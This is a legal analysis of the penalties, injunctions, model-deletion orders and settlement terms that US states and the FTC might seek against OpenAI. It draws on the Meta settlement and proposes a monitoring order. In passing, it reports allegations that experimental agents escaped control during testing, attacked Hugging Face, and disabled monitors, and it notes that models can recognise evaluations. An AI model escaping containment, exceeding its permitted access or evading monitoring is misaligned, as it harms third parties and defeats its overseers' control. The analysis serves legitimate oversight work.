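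The FTC can still seek refunds under another section, but more slowly. It must first win a final order in its own administrative process, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Advertising a test that the developer had deliberately skipped might meet that standard, but running a weak test and honestly thinking it sufficient probably would not. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did, but they have had less reason to offer large sums since *AMG*.

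Civil penalties punish the company, so the FTC does not have to calculate what customers lost. The FTC can seek them in a first case if a company knowingly broke certain FTC rules, such as the one on children's privacy. No such rule covers safety pledges, so for those the FTC would normally need an existing order against the company. The agency set the maximum at $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and that figure appears still to apply. When a company keeps failing to do what an order requires, each day is a separate violation. A developer that ignored a duty to monitor its models for a year could therefore owe up to about $19.4 million if a judge counted each day.

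### How the count decides a state penalty

States can seek penalties in a first case, and even a small maximum penalty per violation can add up to a very large total. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, or $5,000 per violation in total. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint describes an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents, which took roughly 17,600 separate actions. The table uses those figures, the 80 losses of control that California alleges, and an invented number of readers.

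| What the judge counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four assurances California disputes | 4 | $20,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading assurance | 1 million (assumed) | $5 billion |

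For deception claims, California's courts have usually counted violations by the number of people reached. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's supreme court counted the people who heard the misrepresentations, not the number of false statements each person heard. An appeals court later allowed a count based on how many people read or responded to a newspaper advertisement, which isn't the same as the newspaper's circulation. OpenAI's web traffic records could therefore be more useful to the state than its records of the attack. Counting agents or their actions would make more sense for a claim that the testing itself was unfair or unlawful.

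The state also has to prove what each audience received. California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and the trial judge set a penalty of $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. In 2022 an appeals court cut the total from $344 million to $302 million because the state had not shown what the company's salespeople said in conversation.

Judges rarely have to impose the maximum. California law tells them to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much the defendant owns. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and it has grown since. Even at the 2025 rate, the $88 million penalty counted by incidents is less than two days' revenue and would hardly affect the company's decisions. The $5 billion penalty counted by readers is about three months' revenue, and might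 lead an appeals court to ask whether it was unconstitutionally excessive.

### Deleting the model

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete technology they built by deceiving people. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, and that Everalbum used their photos to develop face recognition technology it sold to other businesses. Under the 2021 settlement, the company paid nothing but had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos.

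Orders to delete a model rest on the principle that a company should not keep the product of data it had no right to use. Deletion would therefore suit a case where a developer trained on customers' conversations after promising not to. It is poorly suited to a broken promise about testing, because skipping a test adds nothing to the model. Deletion would also harm customers who had built their business around the model, when the developer could instead withdraw it, run the test and release it again. If the developer had published the weights, other people would still have copies.

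Deletion makes more sense when the model exists only because the developer broke its pledge. Suppose a developer promises not to train a model above a certain capability until it has strong security, and trains one anyway. Even then, a judge might instead order the developer to lock the model away until the security is ready, since that removes the danger without destroying something worth billions of dollars.

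### What the state suits ask for

The remedies sought against OpenAI range from ordinary corrections of advertising to control over its research. Florida wants damages, penalties and disgorgement (giving up profits), according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight states are also suing, and the remedies they want vary with their laws, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas, one of the eight, wants a court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented".

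The table also includes one request by the nonprofits that sued in November, because that request is the most direct attempt to limit self-improving models. In its complaint, California cites the race towards such models as a reason for stronger safeguards.

| Request | Who wants it | Link to a proven deception | Could a court supervise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop misleading claims and disclose risks | Florida and the eight states | Direct | Yes, by comparing statements with records |
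| Give up profits | California and Florida | Only for profits the conduct produced | Yes, after one difficult calculation |
| Outside approval of new models | Texas before release, Florida before development | Fairly close if the company lied about testing | With expert help |
| Halt advanced testing | Arkansas | Weak, since honest statements would also end the deception | Only if the order defines adequate safeguards |
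| Stop AI from directing AI research | The nonprofits | None, because they allege a nuisance | With great difficulty |

Disgorgement, an order to surrender profits, may yield little. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law could recover only what the defendant had taken from them, but since 2024 a statute has let the attorney general seek a company's profits. The Associated Press reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from its allegedly risky practices. An internal experiment has no sales, so the state would have to show how much sooner or more cheaply OpenAI launched a product because it did too little monitoring. If OpenAI spent more on developing that product than it earned, it could argue that there was no profit to surrender.

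#### How far an order can go beyond the lie

An agency's order can go beyond banning the exact statement it challenged. Since *Jacob Siegel v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court has required the FTC's remedy to be reasonably related to the unlawful practice. The FTC can therefore ban similar claims about other products, or make a company keep records that would reveal a repeat violation. Lawyers call this "fencing in". State courts have their own rules, but judges usually apply a similar test.

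A developer that falsely said it monitored its experiments could end the deception by monitoring them or by no longer saying that it does. Ordering it to monitor them needs a further justification, such as a history of broken assurances. Nuisance law provides that justification more easily because the wrong is the danger itself. So if California proves only deception, it should have a good claim to truthful reporting and outside checks. If it also wants to control how OpenAI trains its models, it would be safer proving nuisance or unfairness too.

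#### Why the wording has to be precise

An order must also be specific enough for a judge to tell whether the company has obeyed it. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme after its patient records leaked through file-sharing software. The court found the order unenforceable because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do, so a judge would end up managing the laboratory's security through repeated disputes.

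Arkansas's request has the same weakness. Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and a blanket halt on testing could stop the experiments that reveal a model's dangers. A court could more easily enforce an order barring experimental models from running with internet access unless a named monitoring system is working.

#### Florida's request for an immediate order

Florida has gone furthest in seeking an order before trial. In late September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval while the case continues. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the state also wants the company barred from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, from calling it safe, accurate or reliable, from giving it false human attributes, and from using tricks to prolong conversations.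 As of late November, the judge did not appear to have ruled on the motion.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier uses OpenAI's own calls for restraint against it, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). The argument is clever but incomplete, because Altman had called for restraint across the industry, and a company can support a rule for everyone without agreeing to be the only one bound by it. OpenAI could also point out that it had already paused training of its most capable models. But the pause is weak evidence that a court order is unnecessary, since California says it lasted only from 25 September to 1 October.

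Geography is a bigger obstacle. The Florida provision behind the motion allows an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that it reaches further. A judge in Highlands County could probably keep a new model from Florida's consumers but would have much more trouble stopping OpenAI from training one elsewhere. California is better placed because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

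### What coordinated suits obtained from Meta

Attorneys general can win large settlements by acting together. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook teenagers and misled the public about the harm. The agreement covered 48 states and ended a trial in Oakland involving 29 of them, which had sued in 2023. According to Mekelburg, in *Meta's $18 billion social media settlement*, it also resolved state privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica for $459 million. Meta denied liability, and the deal needed a judge's approval.

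Meta guaranteed about $12.7 billion of its $18 billion settlement with US states, to be paid over ten years. It would pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube made comparable payments and, along with Snap, imposed similar limits on teenagers. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the $201 billion in 2025 revenue reported in Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day.

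The changes to its products are more unusual:

- a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift
- no access for them between midnight and 6 a.m. by default
- hidden "like" counts
- better age checks, with targets for how often they mistake a minor for an adult
- regular outside audits of those checks

An independent auditor would also review Meta's compliance for five years, according to The Western Journal's *Zuckerberg's Meta Agrees to Pay $18 Billion and Place Strict Limits*.

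Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, praised the age checks because they come with measurements, independent testing and goals. He wanted Meta judged "on effectiveness, not effort" (Boston 25 News, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). But he criticised the agreement for letting Meta define harm, and for limiting how long teenagers spend on the apps without changing what the apps recommend to them. An AI settlement could repeat those mistakes if it limited who may use a model but let the developer decide which of the model's behaviours are dangerous.

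Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts", and New Mexico had already secured almost $1 billion by winning its own trial. A developer that settles with most states may therefore still face lawsuits from the most determined ones.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October hope to repeat the approach. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 bills, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). But the states that sued Meta had years of its internal documents to use at trial, while the OpenAI suits have barely begun. Meta also knew how to build a time limit, whereas nobody has shown that a developer can reliably contain its most capable models, so a settlement could not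 simply require that.

The clause about TikTok and YouTube may be the most useful one to copy. OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry, and a settlement with the company could make some of its duties stricter once its main rivals accept the same ones. The basic duties would have to apply from the start, or every developer could wait for the others to go first.

### What an order for an AI developer might contain

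Suppose a state or the FTC proves that a developer told the public it constantly monitored its experimental models when it did not. An order modelled on the one Facebook accepted in 2019 might require the developer to:

1. make no false statement about how it tests, monitors or contains any model, released or not
2. keep a written list of safety controls, each with a measurable standard
3. give an independent board committee the power to stop a training run
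4. pay for an independent assessor, approved by the agency, with access to models, logs and staff
5. report every serious loss of control within 72 hours
6. have its chief executive certify compliance every quarter

The third item has a partial precedent. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee did not prevent the hack. An order would need to have the people who monitor the models report directly to the committee, rather than leave it to rely on summaries from management. The order should also protect staff who contact the assessor. Iowa's attorney general and others in a coalition of 15 states have similarly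 asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers.

The assessor would have to attack the models, read their logs and check whether the monitoring catches a staged escape, which an accounting firm could not do. Passing a test would not be enough, because models can sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated. Few organisations have the skills for this work, and many of those depend on developers for access or income, so the order should bar the assessor from other paid work for the company. The government's antitrust settlement with Microsoft, which a court approved in 2002, is a better example to follow than Facebook's order. It created a committee of three software experts who could inspect Microsoft's source code and question its staff, at the company's expense.

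Secrecy would be harder to handle than it was at Facebook, because a full report might describe how to bypass a model's safeguards or steal its weights, and an assessor's copy would give thieves another target. The assessor could work on the developer's premises and send the agency a confidential report. The public could still receive a short version with the number and severity of incidents and a pass or fail for each control. Without that version, outsiders would know no more about whether the order was working than they do with Meta.

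Facebook's order normally required an assessment every two years, which would also be too slow for this purpose, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only two and a half days. An AI order would need to link assessments to each major training run and set conditions, such as an agent disabling its monitors, that stop the run automatically. The assessor would have to approve a restart, and a judge would be available within days if the company objected. Since the technology changes quickly, the order should also state how either side can ask to revise it. Meta and the FTC have spent more than three years arguing about how their order can be revised.

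The largest change is that the order would have to apply from the moment a model in training can run code or reach a network. Facebook had to review privacy risks before it released a product, but OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and one of the models involved had not been released. A developer would fight this requirement hardest, because it would let an outsider delay research that competitors are free to continue.

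A judge might hesitate to impose all this for a false statement about monitoring, but a developer can agree to it. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a settlement approved by a court may provide more than the court could have ordered after a trial. The strictest order is therefore likely to come from a settlement with a developer that wants to avoid a trial, and its terms will depend on how much the state can already prove.
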